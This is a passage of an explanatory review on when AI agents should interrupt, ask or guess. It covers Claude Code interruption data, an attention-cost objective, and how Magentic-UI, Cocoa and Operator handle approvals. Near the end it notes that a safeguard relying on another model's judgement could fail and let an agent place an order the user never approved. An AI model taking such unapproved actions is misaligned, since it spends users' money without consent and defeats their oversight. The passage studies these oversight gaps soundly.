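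| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons for interruptions, 19% in total, may not involve a mistake by the agent. A competence-aware system that counted every interruption as an override would learn from these cases that it needed more supervision. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish a user who is correcting an error from one who has finished for the day.

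Company data of this kind can show what large numbers of people do with a real product, but not whether users approved the right actions or how many mistakes they missed. A user who never interrupts may have an excellent agent or, like the careless supervisor, may not be reading its output. The agent asks more questions about difficult tasks, which suggests that it responds to uncertainty, but Anthropic notes that it may still ask at the wrong moments.

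The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so their behaviour does not show how an average user would change with practice.

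Claude classified the reasons for the stops, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the sessions by hand. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, which matters because Anthropic sells the agent and concludes from the data that a legal requirement for people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Claude Code is also mainly a programming tool, and programmers can often find an agent's mistakes by running tests.

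### Deciding when a question is worth asking

Some recent work gives the cost of a question an explicit place in the agent's objective. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a budget for how often an agent may interrupt its user and evaluates each session by

U = R − λA

where R is the reward for completing the task, A is the cost to the user's attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. A depends on the number of questions, with surcharges for those that take effort to read or have little justification. A language model scores these surcharges. The paper reports that its savings in attention cost depend little on how heavily the surcharges count.

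Suppose a question would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, success is worth 1, and the question has an attention cost of 1.5. The agent should ask the question only if λ is below about 0.13. Mouaddib and colleagues' planner makes the same kind of trade-off, but it also tracks how attentive the operator currently is. The surcharges depend only on the question, so a clear and useful question would have the same surcharges whether the user was at the desk or asleep.

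Whether an agent should ask or guess can depend more on the user's availability than on the wording of the request. Suppose an agent has to choose between two file formats, guesses wrong 20% of the time, and needs 30 minutes to redo the work after a wrong guess. Guessing adds an average of 6 minutes of rework. If the user is at the desk and answers within a minute, the agent should ask, unless the interruption is very unwelcome. If the user has gone home and won't answer for 12 hours, the agent should guess, tell the user which format it chose, and continue.

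When an agent must decide whether to delete what may be the only copy of a database, it should ask the user and work on something else until they reply. Waiting often does no harm, so stopping safely is usually easier for software than for a car. However, the user or a colleague may edit the files in the meantime, so the agent should reread them before it resumes.

An agent that expects the user to leave soon should also ask its questions early, just as a car should request a handover well before the exit. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) examines when the timing of clarification matters in long tasks. The agent can't always ask everything at the start, because some questions only arise during the work. In both Cocoa studies, for example, researchers revised their plans after the results of earlier steps made it clearer what they wanted to explore.

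### Which parts of the formal models the agents have

The agents contain counterparts to many parts of the formal models, though most of these are instructions or fixed rules instead of estimates.

| Part of a formal model | Closest counterpart in the agents |
|---|---|
| List of who can act | The user's description in Magentic-UI; the default assignments in Cocoa |
| Levels of autonomy | Takeover, permission requests and watch mode in Operator |
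| Probability that a handover works | No explicit estimate in Magentic-UI or Cocoa |
| Belief about the operator's skill | No explicit estimate in Magentic-UI or Cocoa |
| Cost of attention | An instruction to ask for help as a last resort in Magentic-UI; λA in *Ask Less, Ask Better* |
| Avoidance of dead ends | Approval of irreversible actions in Magentic-UI |
| Shared plan | Editable steps in Magentic-UI and Cocoa |

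The studies give only indirect evidence that the missing estimates matter. In *τ²-Bench*, agents from 2025 did worse when they had to work through a customer, and worse still when the customer was unskilled. Later models nearly closed this gap through better general abilities, which suggests that a language model can adapt to a cooperative user from the conversation alone. Complaints that Magentic-UI ignored changes show that it failed to update a shared plan, but an estimate of the user's skill or availability might not have prevented this.

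A direct test would compare the same agent with and without an estimate of when its user will respond, with participants who leave and come back. Neither the Magentic-UI nor the Cocoa study ran such a test. Their participants were present throughout the laboratory sessions, so the lack of an estimate could do little harm.

The formal models also offer guarantees, such as that the two-controller car always aborts a handover in time, however wrong its estimate of the driver is. A language model's training and instructions make a behaviour likely but do not guarantee it. The software around the model can set a stricter limit. In Magentic-UI, an action that developers have labelled "always irreversible" goes to the user for approval, whatever the language model recommends. For an ambiguous button, the protection depends on another language model's judgement, and a mistake could let the agent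 place an order the user never approved.
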